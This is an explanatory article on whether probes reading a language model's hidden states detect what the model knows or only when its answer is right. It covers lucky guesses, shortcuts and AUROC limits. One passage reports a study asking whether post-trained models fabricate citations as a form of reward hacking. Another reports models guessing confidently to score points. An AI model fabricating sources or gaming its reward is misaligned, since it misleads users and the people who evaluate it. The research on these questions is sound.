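# Do correctness probes detect what a language model knows, or only when its answer is right?

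## Correctness probes and lucky right answers

A correctness probe is a small classifier that uses a language model's internal activity to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. Researchers build them partly to catch errors with little computation and partly to learn whether a model has an internal signal of what it knows. The probes often predict well above chance, but it is less clear what they detect, because a model can give a right answer without knowing it.

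Take the question "Where was Astrid Lindgren born?" and suppose that three models all answer "Sweden". One of them has a stored link between the author and her birthplace and produces the answer from that link, which is recall. Another has no such link, but the name looks Swedish, and people with Swedish names mostly come from Sweden. That is a shortcut: a cue that often gives the right answer without the fact. The last model has nothing to go on and picks a country, a random guess. A grader marks all three right. (The example adapts one from Saynova, Hagström and colleagues (2024), in *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?*, who contrast knowing Lindgren's birthplace with assuming it from her name.)

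In practice, the three models are usually one model answering three different questions. It recalls some answers, infers others from a name and guesses the rest, but all its right answers get the same label. A lucky right answer is one that came from a shortcut or a random guess.

### How to build a probe

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, and each layer updates a token's list using only that list and the lists of earlier tokens. The lists at each layer are called hidden states. The hidden state at the last token of a question can therefore depend on the whole question but not on anything after it. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) mainly uses Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers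 in each hidden state.

The model uses its final layer to compute a probability for every possible next token. In greedy decoding, it adds the most probable token to the text and repeats, so the same question always gets the same answer. This makes grading simple but hides guesswork. A model that puts 6% on Sweden and 5% on each of several other countries will answer "Sweden" every time, as will a model that puts 98% on Sweden.

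In *No Answer Needed*, Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025) studied correctness probes in six open models. They first collected about 60,000 questions from the public trivia set TriviaQA, plus smaller sets on which countries cities are in, the birth years of notable people, Olympic medals, simple sums and school word problems. They chose sets on which the models do neither very well nor very badly, because a probe needs many right and wrong answers to learn from.

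They ran each question through the model and saved the hidden states at the question's final token, at every second layer in the smaller models and every fourth in the larger. They then generated the model's answer with greedy decoding and compared it with the reference answer, recording 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an "I don't know".

The classifier itself is about as simple as a classifier can be. Average the hidden states of all the questions that the model got right, average those of the questions that it got wrong, and subtract one average from the other. The result is a direction $w$ in the space of hidden states, and the score of a new hidden state $h$ is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint $\mu$ between the two averages:

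$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w\rVert}, \qquad w = \mu_{\text{right}} - \mu_{\text{wrong}}$$

Many other teams, including Poulis and colleagues, instead fit the direction by logistic regression, which converts the score to a number between 0 and 1. In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) warn against reading that number as the probability that the model knows the answer, because a score of 0.5 may mean either that the model is uncertain or only that the probe cannot classify the answer.

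Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues set aside 10,000 trivia questions to choose a single layer to probe. Early layers did poorly, and performance levelled off around the middle of the stack. The researchers split the remaining trivia questions into five parts, fitted the direction on four and tested it on the fifth, rotating until each part had served as the test. Testing on held-out questions matters because each hidden state contains thousands of numbers, so a classifier can easily fit accidental patterns in the questions it learned from.

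The usual measure of a probe's success is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one. Suppose two right answers score 2.0 and 0.5, and two wrong answers score 1.0 and −1.0. The right answer has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs of a right and a wrong answer, so the AUROC is 0.75. A probe that ranks every right answer above every wrong one gets 1. A probe that ranks at random gets 0.5, as does one that gives every answer the same score. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't require a cut-off.

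In Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, the largest model in the study, the probe used a direction fitted only on trivia. It scored 0.826 on held-out trivia, 0.880 on the questions about cities, and 0.499 on the word problems, which is chance.

This procedure does not depend on how the model arrived at an answer. The average for right answers therefore includes those the model recalled, reached by a shortcut or guessed, in whatever proportions the questions produce.

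### In-advance, after-answer and statement probes

The probe just described is an in-advance probe, which reads the hidden state after the question and before any answer. It could in principle pick up the question's topic, how hard such questions tend to be, how familiar the subject is to the model, or an answer the model has already worked out internally. In-advance probes can also work outside trivia. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) describes a probe that predicts, before a model has written any of a program, whether the program will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881 on held-out tasks. Prompt length alone gave 0.657, so the probe picks up more than length, but length is only one of many features that could make a programming task hard.

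An in-advance probe cannot detect which answer the model gives. If the model samples its answers instead of decoding greedily, it may output "Sweden" once and "Norway" the next time, and the probe's score will be the same for both.

After-answer probes avoid this limit by reading hidden states once the answer is in the text. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) compared reading positions on the same data and found that probes worked best at the answer itself, such as the token "Hartford" in a sentence about the capital of Connecticut. For Mistral-7b-instruct, a probe scored 0.76 at the end of a trivia question and 0.85 at the answer token. The gap was wider on mathematics, 0.72 against 0.92. The extra information could be a check of the answer against stored facts, but it could also be something simpler, such as the answer's wording, how probable the model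 found it, or the fact that some answers are right more often than others.

Probes on true and false statements are a third kind, though papers often discuss them together with the other two. The model reads a finished sentence, such as "The city of Paris is in France", rather than answering a question, and the probe predicts whether the sentence is true. The probe might detect agreement with what the model has stored, or it might detect features of the sentence itself. Poulis and colleagues found a case of the latter. Probes that they fitted on plain statements at layers 4 to 10 ranked those statements almost perfectly, but on negated ones ("The city of Paris is not in Australia") the AUROC fell to about 0, which means the probes ranked nearly every false sentence above the true ones. Only probes in the middle layers ranked both kinds of statement correctly.

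Luck affects statement probes differently, because the model gives no answer that could be right by chance. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad give the example "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which anyone can label false by checking a map. But if a model's training data never mentioned Bissau, the model has not learned where the city is, and the label "false" describes the world rather than anything in the model.

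### When a true answer falls short of knowledge

Philosophers worried about lucky truths long before language models existed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Analysis of Knowledge* (2001) gives the classic starting point, which is that someone knows something if it is true, they believe it, and they are justified in believing it. The third condition rules out guesses. A man who is sure, for no reason, that a coin will land tails does not know that it will, even if it does.

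Gettier (1963), in *Is Justified True Belief Knowledge?*, showed that a justified belief can still be true only by luck. In one of his cases, Smith has strong evidence that his friend Jones owns a Ford. Smith picks a city at random and validly concludes that either Jones owns a Ford or another friend, Brown, is in Barcelona. He has no idea where Brown is. Jones doesn't own a Ford and is driving a rented car, but Brown happens to be in Barcelona. Smith therefore has a true belief with good grounds for it, but hardly anyone would say that he knows it.

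A similar case can be constructed for a language model. Lindgren was born near Vimmerby, in southern Sweden. Suppose a model has stored the falsehood that she was born in Stockholm and uses it to answer "Sweden" when asked for her country of birth. The answer is right, but it is based on a falsehood that looks like a solid stored fact.

Models may not have beliefs at all, but Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, suggest a thin reading on which a model believes a statement if it gives that statement high confidence compared with the alternatives. They also point out that much of the research on language models counts a model as knowing a fact if it fills in a blank correctly. By that standard, all three Lindgren models know where she was born. The standard is reasonable for some purposes, since a teacher who asks pupils for the capital of Austria may just want to count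 how many write "Vienna". But the standard doesn't distinguish knowing an answer from getting it right by luck.

On most accounts, neither a random guess nor a shortcut counts as knowledge, but they cause different problems for a probe. A random guess is right a quarter of the time on a question with four options, and rarely on an open question about a year or a country, which has many more possible answers. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues avoided multiple-choice questions for this reason, and they judge the effect of random guessing on their data to be negligible.

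That seems right for random guesses, but a model can still use shortcuts to answer open questions correctly. One of their questions is which country Hungerford is in, and a model that has stored nothing about the town could answer correctly because the name sounds English. Saynova and colleagues describe a related cue that does not involve the subject. A model may complete "Adam Doe was born in" with "London" because "was born in" and "London" often occur together in its training text. Shortcuts like these succeed regularly and for reasons visible in the question, so a probe can learn to recognise the questions on which they work. Lucky random guesses follow no pattern that the probe could learn, and only add noise to the labels.

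*Why Didn't It Check?* (2026) describes an experiment in which luck was part of the design. Language models with access to tools answered questions that were missing a piece of evidence, which the models could look up. Each visible prompt had two hidden versions of the facts, one that made the model's answer right and one that made it wrong. In 64 cases that needed evidence, the models gave 21 answers without support, and 11 of those were right by accident, which is close to the half expected from the design. A hidden state depends only on the text the model has processed, so until the model sees the evidence, its hidden states are the same in both versions, and no probe that reads them can distinguish the lucky answer from the error.

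### Knowledge in the model, and the probe's score

Discussions of probes often confuse two questions. The first is whether a model's right answer amounts to knowledge, which depends on how the model produced the answer and on what knowledge requires, not on any probe. The second is whether the probe scores known answers higher than lucky ones. A model might recall most of its answers while the probe responds only to how easy the questions are. The probe could still have a high AUROC, because models tend to get easy questions right.

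*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) gives direct evidence that a probe trained on correctness labels can track something else. Lu sampled several answers to each question from four open models and asked each model, in a separate step, whether it believed its own answer was correct. Lu then selected the right answers that the model rejected and the wrong answers that it endorsed. A probe that tracked correctness would score the right answers higher. Lu fitted a simple difference-of-averages probe to correctness labels alone, on either mathematics or film trivia, and tested it on the conflicting cases from the other subject. In all eight comparisons, the probe favoured the wrong answers that the model endorsed. Because the test used only selected cases with confident verdicts, it does not measure how often the conflict arises in ordinary use. The conflict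 can go unnoticed because a model's verdict on its own answer is usually right, and in those cases a probe that tracks the verdict looks as good as one that tracks correctness.

Even a perfect reading of the model's confidence would not settle whether it knows the answer. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts Colin Radford's case of Albert, who takes a quiz on English history. Albert thinks he is guessing when he says that Queen Elizabeth died in 1603, but he gets this and most of the other answers right because he once learned them and never forgot. Radford held that Albert knows the date. Other philosophers disagree, but if Radford is right, a probe that tracked confidence would, in a case like this, give a low score to an answer the model knew.

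There are four views of what correctness probes detect. The simplest is that they detect what the model knows, or at least its own signal of whether it can answer, and the results of Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues support this. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that hidden states instead mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something, true or not. A third view is that the probes detect question difficulty and answer wording, which another model could also pick up. Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Masked by Consensus* by predicting one model's successes from the hidden states of another. On the fourth view, which comes from the theory of knowledge, knowing requires a true answer that also holds up, or changes as it should, when circumstances differ a little, and labels of right and wrong contain no information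 about that.

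## How far labels of right and wrong can separate knowledge from luck

Since a correctness label does not record how the model reached its answer, how much it reveals about knowledge depends on how often the model is right without knowing. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share $K$ of the questions and always gets those right. It guesses on the rest and is right with probability $g$. Its accuracy $A$, and the share $L$ of its right answers that are lucky, are

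$$A = K + (1-K)g, \qquad L = \frac{(1-K)g}{K + (1-K)g}$$

### Random luck

Suppose a model answers 100 questions with four options each. It knows the answers to 60 and guesses at random on the other 40, getting 10 of those right. One in seven of its 70 right answers is therefore lucky, and its other 30 answers are wrong.

A perfect knowledge detector would score every known question 1 and every guessed question 0. There are 70 × 30 = 2,100 pairs of a right and a wrong answer. In 1,800 of them, the model knew the right answer, and the detector ranks it above the wrong one. In the other 300, both answers are guesses with the same score, and each tie counts as half. The detector's AUROC on correctness is therefore (1,800 + 150) / 2,100 = 0.929.

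No in-advance probe can be expected to beat that. A random guess uses no relevant information, so before the answer appears, nothing in the hidden state distinguishes guesses that will be right from those that will be wrong. Any in-advance probe therefore ranks those 300 pairs at chance, and the detector already ranks the other 1,800 correctly.

Greedy decoding does not remove this limit, because a guess that the model repeats every time can still be right by luck.

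In general the limit is $1 - L/2$, and it varies a lot with the kind of question and with how much the model knows:

| Questions | $K$ | $g$ | Accuracy | Lucky share of right answers | Highest expected AUROC in advance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four options | 0.6 | 1/4 | 0.70 | 14% | 0.929 |
| Yes or no | 0.6 | 1/2 | 0.80 | 25% | 0.875 |
| Day of the year | 0.6 | 1/365 | 0.60 | 0.2% | 0.999 |
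| Four options, model that knows little | 0.2 | 1/4 | 0.40 | 50% | 0.750 |

Accuracy alone does not determine the lucky share. A model with an accuracy of 0.70 might know 70% of the answers and never guess right, or it might know 40% and guess half of the rest correctly. In the second case, three in seven of its right answers are lucky. Rearranging the first formula gives $K = (A-g)/(1-g)$, but $g$ has to come from something other than the labels, such as the number of options.

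Still, random luck does limited damage, because it lowers the AUROC of every in-advance probe without changing which probe is best. Let $R$ be the chance that a probe ranks a known question above a guessed one. A share $1-L$ of the right answers are known, and the rest look just like the wrong answers, so

$$\text{AUROC on correctness} = (1-L)\,R + \frac{L}{2}$$

A probe with a higher $R$ always has a higher AUROC. The direction that a difference-of-averages probe learns doesn't change either. With enough questions, the average hidden state of the right answers is a mixture, $(1-L)\,\mu_{\text{known}} + L\,\mu_{\text{guessed}}$, and that of the wrong answers is simply $\mu_{\text{guessed}}$. Subtracting one from the other gives

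$$w = (1-L)\,(\mu_{\text{known}} - \mu_{\text{guessed}})$$

Random luck adds noise to the labels, but the probe still finds the direction that labels of knowledge would have given. The vector is shorter, which doesn't affect the probe's score because the score is divided by the vector's length. *Learning from Corrupted Binary Labels via Class-Probability Estimation* (2015) gives a more general result: when labels are wrong at fixed rates, a learner can optimise AUROC without knowing those rates.

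### Predictable luck

Shortcuts are different because a probe can learn which questions they tend to work on. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60 of 100 questions. On another 20 it uses a reliable shortcut, such as inferring a person's country of birth from their name, and on the last 20 it uses an unreliable one, such as assuming that people were born in their country's capital.

| How the model answers | Questions | Right | Wrong |
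|---|---|---|---|
| Knows the answer | 60 | 60 | 0 |
| Reliable shortcut (80%) | 20 | 16 | 4 |
| Unreliable shortcut (10%) | 20 | 2 | 18 |

There are now 78 right answers and 22 wrong ones, which make 1,716 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The perfect knowledge detector scores the right answer higher in the 60 × 22 = 1,320 pairs in which the model knew it. It scores both answers equally in the other 396 pairs, which count half each and add 198. Its AUROC is 1,518 / 1,716 = 0.885.

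The best possible predictor of correctness in advance instead scores each question by the model's chance of getting it right, which is 1, 0.8 or 0.1. It correctly ranks the same 1,320 pairs, plus the 16 × 18 = 288 that pair a right answer from the reliable shortcut with a wrong one from the unreliable shortcut. Ties add 32 within the reliable shortcut and 18 within the unreliable one. It ranks the remaining 8 pairs in the wrong order. Its AUROC is 1,658 / 1,716 = 0.966, so a researcher who chooses by AUROC will pick it over the detector of knowledge.

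If the researcher then accepts every question that scores above 0.5, the accepted set contains the 60 known questions and the 20 with the reliable shortcut. The model gets 95% of these right, but for a quarter of them it uses the shortcut and does not know the answer.

In this example, the best correctness predictor scores every known question above the rest, so a cut-off of 0.9 would separate knowledge from shortcuts perfectly. But the labels don't show where to put the cut-off, since a group of questions with 80% right answers could reflect a decent shortcut or a patchy memory. Real probes are also cruder than the best predictor. A probe that gives the same high score to known questions and those with the reliable shortcut has an AUROC of 0.896 on correctness, which is still higher than the perfect knowledge detector's. Its AUROC at separating known questions from the rest is only 0.75,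 compared with 1 for the detector.

Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, in *Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption*, give some support to the objection. They prove that for a broad class of label errors, including errors that depend on the item, a method that learns the best ranking for the corrupted labels also learns the best ranking for the true ones. But the theorem applies to methods that approach the best possible ranking as they get more data, and a linear probe may never do so.

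The difference-of-averages probe shows how the problem arises. With the numbers above, its direction is approximately

$$w \approx 0.77\,\mu_{\text{known}} + 0.02\,\mu_{\text{reliable}} - 0.79\,\mu_{\text{unreliable}}$$

Training on labels of knowledge would have given the direction $\mu_{\text{known}} - 0.5\,\mu_{\text{reliable}} - 0.5\,\mu_{\text{unreliable}}$. Questions with the reliable shortcut have almost no influence on the direction learned from correctness labels, so nothing in the training pushes their scores below those of known questions. Predictable luck therefore misdirects the probe, whereas random luck blurs the label. More data would only estimate the same averages more precisely. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues found that 2,560 trivia questions already gave a direction as good as the one from all 48,540.

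Grading errors can do the same. Santilli, Goliński and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models*, prove that a bias shared by a confidence measure and a grading method systematically shifts the AUROC ranking of confidence measures. In their experiments, the shared bias was answer length. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (2026) finds that graders that check an answer against a reference text tend to mark correct extra detail as false. Removing the extra detail cut the rate of these false alarms from 52.9% to 23.2%. An after-answer probe trained on those labels could learn to detect elaborate answers.

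### Reading the answer as well as the question

The limit of 0.929 in the four-option example does not apply to after-answer probes, because a model may recognise a right answer that it could not have found.

There is good evidence that a probe can recognize a right answer that the model fails to produce. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025) trained a linear after-answer probe on three open models and used it to score candidate answers to about 1,700 questions chosen to be hard to guess. On 56% of the questions, a model's 1,000 sampled answers were all wrong, so the researchers added the right answer by hand. On 9% of the questions, the probe scored the right answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it in those samples.

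An after-answer probe could therefore recognise that some lucky guesses are right. Suppose that in the four-option example it recognises every right answer. Its AUROC on correctness is then 1, but it gives the 10 lucky answers the same score as the 60 known ones. Its AUROC for separating known questions from guessed ones is therefore only 0.875, compared with 1 for the perfect knowledge detector. Reading the answer has made the probe worse at detecting knowledge, even though it now predicts correctness better.

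Whether that is a defect depends on what counts as knowing. Gekhman and colleagues measure knowledge of a fact by how often a scoring method ranks right answers above plausible wrong ones. By that definition, a model knows the right answer if its hidden states distinguish it from wrong ones, even if the model produced it by chance. However, a model can also recognize an answer through a shortcut, since the name Astrid Lindgren suggests "Sweden" just as much after the model answers as before. If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it can't tell the right date from a wrong one, even when the date is already in the text.

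### Why models guess instead of abstaining

A model that said "I don't know" whenever it did not know would give no lucky answers. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) that the usual tests reward guessing instead. A typical test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong answer or an abstention, so a guess with any chance $p > 0$ of being right has a higher expected score ($p$) than abstaining (0). OpenAI's summary of the paper, also titled *Why language models hallucinate* (2025), gives the example of guessing someone's birthday, where a random date has a 1-in-365 chance of earning the point. Of ten influential tests that Kalai and colleagues reviewed, nine gave no credit for abstaining and one gave partial credit.

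Their remedy is to subtract $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer and to state the rule in the question. Guessing then pays only if

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0,$$

which simplifies to $p > t$. With $t = 0.9$ a mistake costs 9 points, so a model should answer only if it is more than 90% likely to be right.

Kalai and colleagues trace the gaps that models fill with guesses to pretraining, in which a model learns to predict ordinary text, rather than to the tests. Birthdays, unlike spelling, don't follow patterns that a model can learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, their analysis implies that a model that has only been pretrained will give wrong dates at least about a fifth of the time.

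A later experiment shows how much the inclination to guess can change the labels. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, gave GPT-5-mini 4,326 short factual questions, first without scoring rules and then with a statement that mistakes carried no penalty:

| GPT-5-mini | Right | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scoring rule stated | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
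| Told that mistakes cost nothing | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

If the model treated the other questions the same way in both runs, it got about 9% of the newly answered ones right, and those right answers made up roughly a quarter of all its right answers in the second run. Some may be facts it had learned but was not confident about, like Albert's date for the death of Queen Elizabeth. In any case, a researcher training a probe on the second run would have had about six more right answers per hundred questions, although the model had learned nothing between the runs.

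Ackermann and Emanuilov (2025), in *Incentives or Ontology?*, reject the explanation from incentives. They argue that a language model must always produce a next token and has no internal representation of what it knows, so "I don't know" is just another learned pattern of text. In their view, only an external check can prevent false answers, and they report that a system which blocks answers unsupported by a structured database prevented all of them. But the success of an external check doesn't show that internal signals are useless. GPT-5-mini was right on about 43% of the questions it chose to answer in the first run, against about 9% of those it answered only when told to guess. Some internal signal made it more likely to abstain on questions it would have got wrong, though that signal could reflect how hard a question looks rather than what the model knows.

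It is harder to show that rewards in training caused the guessing. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared models' answers to 900 questions about law, science and medicine before and after post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Fabricated citations rose from 4.8% to 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the base models overall. However, the rise was not concentrated where Naboulsi had predicted the strongest incentive to fabricate, and the models may have been following the instruction to cite something. Naboulsi concludes "possibly, but not proven", because proof would require changing the reward during training.

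*Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) did change the reward, but for answers rather than citations. Its models earned some credit in training for saying "I don't know". Moderate credit significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. Since rewards can evidently make models guess less, it is more plausible that the usual scoring makes them guess more.

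## The view that correctness probes read what the model knows

The simplest explanation for a correctness probe's success is that the model has some internal signal of what it knows and the probe reads it. The evidence for this is stronger than the rate of lucky guesses alone might suggest, especially for questions that are hard to guess.

### P(IK), the probability that "I know"

Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, trained language models to predict which questions they could answer. They called the prediction P(IK), for the probability that "I know", but defined it only in terms of correctness. P(IK) is the probability that the model's answer will be right when the model samples, drawing each token at random according to its own probabilities.

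To get labels, the researchers sampled 30 answers to each trivia question. If 20 were right, the question went into the training data 20 times as "I know" and 10 times as "I don't know". They then added a small extra output to the model, which turns the hidden state at the end of a question into a probability, and trained both the model and the new output on these labels. Training a probe, by contrast, leaves the model unchanged. Some of P(IK)'s success may therefore come from an ability that the training created.

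The largest model had 52 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns in training. The table gives its AUROC, counting a question as known if more than half of the sampled answers were right:

| Task | P(IK) trained on trivia only | P(IK) trained on the first four tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.864 | 0.873 |
| Arithmetic | 0.928 | 0.987 |
| Writing Python functions | 0.687 | 0.881 |
| Last word of a passage | 0.606 | 0.853 |
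| School word problems | 0.624 | 0.752 |

Training on trivia alone generalized to every other task to some degree, but the probabilities on those tasks were mostly too low. On the passages, nearly all the probabilities were low.

P(IK) also changed with information in the prompt, although the model had not been trained for this. For the question "What state's rodeo hall of fame was established in 2013?" it rose from 18% to 78% when a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame came first. Hints for word problems also raised it, good hints more than those that led to a wrong answer, but hints copied from a different problem lowered it. These changes are what we would expect if P(IK) tracks whether the model can answer, but putting the answer next to a question also makes it easier for any reader.

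Kadavath and colleagues themselves raised the worry that P(IK) might only measure how hard a question is in general. They compared two 12-billion-parameter models with the same design but different training text. On the 650 trivia questions that only model A got right, A's average P(IK) was 0.463, against 0.408 on the 826 that only B got right. B's averages on the same two sets were 0.409 and 0.477. Each model gave higher scores on average to the questions it could answer itself, but only by about six percentage points. They also trained P(IK) on B's record of right and wrong answers, which gave an AUROC of 0.872 when they started from B and 0.846 when they started from A. When they used A's record instead, the starting model made no difference. So P(IK) reflects something specific to the model, though not much.

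A model can also have a high P(IK) through luck. Kadavath and colleagues credit the AI researcher Owain Evans with the example "Name a composite integer in the range [1,100]". Of those hundred numbers, 74 are composite, so a model that picked one at random would have a P(IK) of about 0.75 without knowing what "composite" means. Researchers still use the measure in this form. For example, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) estimates P(IK) as the share of 20 sampled answers that match the reference answer.

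### From trivia to cities, birth years and medals

Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues studied a similar question in models they did not retrain. In six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters, they computed the difference-of-averages direction from trivia questions and used it to rank questions of other kinds.

They compared it with two alternatives. The first was to ask the model for its confidence as a percentage. The second was an assessor, a classifier that predicts from the question's text alone whether the model will answer correctly. An OpenAI model converts each question into 3,072 numbers, and they trained the assessor on these numbers and on whether the tested model answered correctly. The assessor has no access to the tested model's hidden states, so it can use only features anyone could read from the question, such as topic and difficulty.

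The table shows the lowest and highest results across the six models. The last column compares the direction with each model's best alternative, in points of 0.01 AUROC.

| Test questions | AUROC of the trivia direction | Lead over the best alternative, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Trivia | 0.734 to 0.826 | −11 to −3 |
| Countries of cities | 0.732 to 0.880 | +7 to +22 |
| Birth years | 0.680 to 0.825 | +6 to +12 |
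| Olympic medals | 0.586 to 0.770 | −4 to +11 |
| Simple sums | 0.782 to 0.858 | −8 to +35 |
| Word problems | 0.499 to 0.601 | −10 to +2 |

An assessor beat the direction on trivia for all six models, so the question itself must contain much of what predicts success there. But the assessors did much worse on cities and birth years, while the direction kept working. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the hidden states contain a real signal of the model's own competence that is missing from the text of the question.

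I would be natural to read the leads as the size of that signal, but the comparison changes two things at once.

The direction and the assessors read different things, but the researchers also fitted them differently, using a difference of averages for the direction and logistic regression or decision trees for the assessors. A simpler method sometimes transfers better simply because it has less room to fit the quirks of its training questions. The result also depends on the alternative used for comparison. When Ashuach and colleagues used other models' hidden states as the alternative, the advantage of a model's own hidden states was about 5% on factual questions where the models disagreed.

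The breadth of the trivia questions also helped. Directions fitted on the smaller sets transferred less reliably and were mostly unrelated to one another, apart from a few pairs such as cities and people. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues suspect that some of these directions capture cues specific to one set of questions.

Even the trivia direction ranks questions on another subject better than it classifies them. For Ministral 8B, it ranked the city questions with an AUROC of 0.840, but its accuracy with a cut-off chosen on trivia was only 0.500, compared with 0.774 for a direction and cut-off fitted on the city questions. P(IK)'s probabilities were also too low outside trivia. A score that indicates knowledge on one subject therefore may not indicate it on another.

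The birth years are probably the best evidence here that the direction tracks knowledge. All the questions are open-ended, so lucky random guesses are rare, but some answers can be inferred without knowing them. A city's name often suggests its country, and a country that is strong in a sport is a fair guess for a gold medal. It is much harder to infer the exact year someone was born from their name and profession. Nearly all the right answers must therefore come from something the model has stored, so the AUROC on correctness is close to the AUROC for separating known birth years from the rest. It ranges from 0.680 to 0.825, which means the direction does separate them, but only roughly. Some of the errors are understandable. One of the highest-scoring wrong answers in Mistral 7B was 1892 for A. A. Milne, who was born in 1882.

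The trivia direction was close to useless on word problems, with an accuracy of 0.50. This was a failure of transfer, because classifiers that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues fitted on the word problems themselves had accuracies of about 0.65 to 0.67. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) trained in-advance probes directly on mathematics and code, and most had an AUROC above 0.7. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model specialised in mathematics, the probe reached 0.84, compared with 0.64 for a classifier based on the words in the problem.

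Lugoloobi and colleagues also used competition problems whose difficulty ratings came from secondary-school students' results. Their probes predicted a model's success better than the students' results did, so the probes were not just detecting what people find hard. But the probes worked less well when the model reasoned for longer. As OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b went from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A non-linear probe still reached 0.76, so some of the signal remained but had become harder for a linear probe to read.

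If models have a signal of what they know, it isn't a single direction that works for every subject. The evidence for a shared direction is mostly limited to facts.

### What "I don't know" answers add

Some of the models that Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues tested answered "I don't know", even though the prompt required an answer in a set format. These questions scored lowest on the trivia direction, below questions that the models answered incorrectly. In Mistral 7B, the correct answers with the highest scores included the birth years of Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein. The researchers suggest that the direction measures confidence.

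The link between the probe's score and abstention is a little less surprising than it looks, because the training labels counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer. A direction fitted on those labels may partly reflect what precedes an abstention. Still, the link connects the score to something the model does, which a high AUROC alone cannot do.

In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) present causal evidence about abstention. They studied Google's Gemma 2 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a hidden state down into many directions, only a few of which are active at once. They classed basketball players, films, cities and songs as known if the model got at least two facts about them right, and as unknown if it got everything wrong. Some directions were active almost only for the known names, and others almost only for the unknown ones.

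The researchers then changed the hidden states along these directions. Strengthening the "unknown" direction made the 2-billion-parameter chat model refuse almost all of 100 questions about unknown names, and it could make the model refuse a question about a famous basketball player. Removing this direction from the model's weights greatly reduced refusals. The unmodified model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" direction.

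This is good evidence that models have an internal signal that controls whether they answer. But the signal reflects whether the model recognises the name, which is different from knowing the fact in question. A model can recognise Astrid Lindgren without having stored where she was born. It would then be inclined to answer, and could guess "Sweden" from the sound of her name. Ferrando and colleagues also acknowledge that a model may have guessed some of the facts they used to label a name as known.

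### Ranking different answers to the same question

An in-advance probe compares different questions, so its score can always be raised by some questions being easier than others. Gekhman and colleagues avoid this by comparing different answers to the same question, which keeps the topic, the difficulty and the fame of the subject constant.

They define knowledge relative to a scoring method $S$, which gives each answer a number. Let $A$ be the set of right answers to a question $q$, including different ways of writing them, and let $W$ be the set of plausible wrong answers. The model's knowledge is the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher:

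$$K_q = \frac{1}{|A|\,|W|}\sum_{a \in A}\sum_{b \in W} \mathbf{1}\big[S(q,a) > S(q,b)\big]$$

The bracket equals 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise, so a tie counts as 0. The full definition averages $K_q$ over all ways of phrasing the question, and a model knows a fact perfectly if the average is 1. In the experiments, Gekhman and colleagues used only one phrasing to save computation.

One of their examples is "Which company is Volvo B58 produced by?" The B58 is a bus, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. Gemma 2 9B gave these scores:

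| Answer | Right? | Probability of generating it | P(True) | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| **Knowledge** | | **3/8** | **5/8** | **8/8** |

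P(True), which Kadavath and colleagues introduced alongside P(IK), is the probability the model gives to "correct" when asked whether a proposed answer is right. Two right answers and four wrong ones make eight pairs. Generation probability ranks "Volvo" above three wrong answers and "Volvo Buses" above none, for a score of 3/8. The probe ranks both right answers above all the wrong ones, so by this definition the model knows the fact perfectly, although it would usually answer "BMW". But the probe's scores are all below 0.5, so it doesn't rate any answer as probably right.

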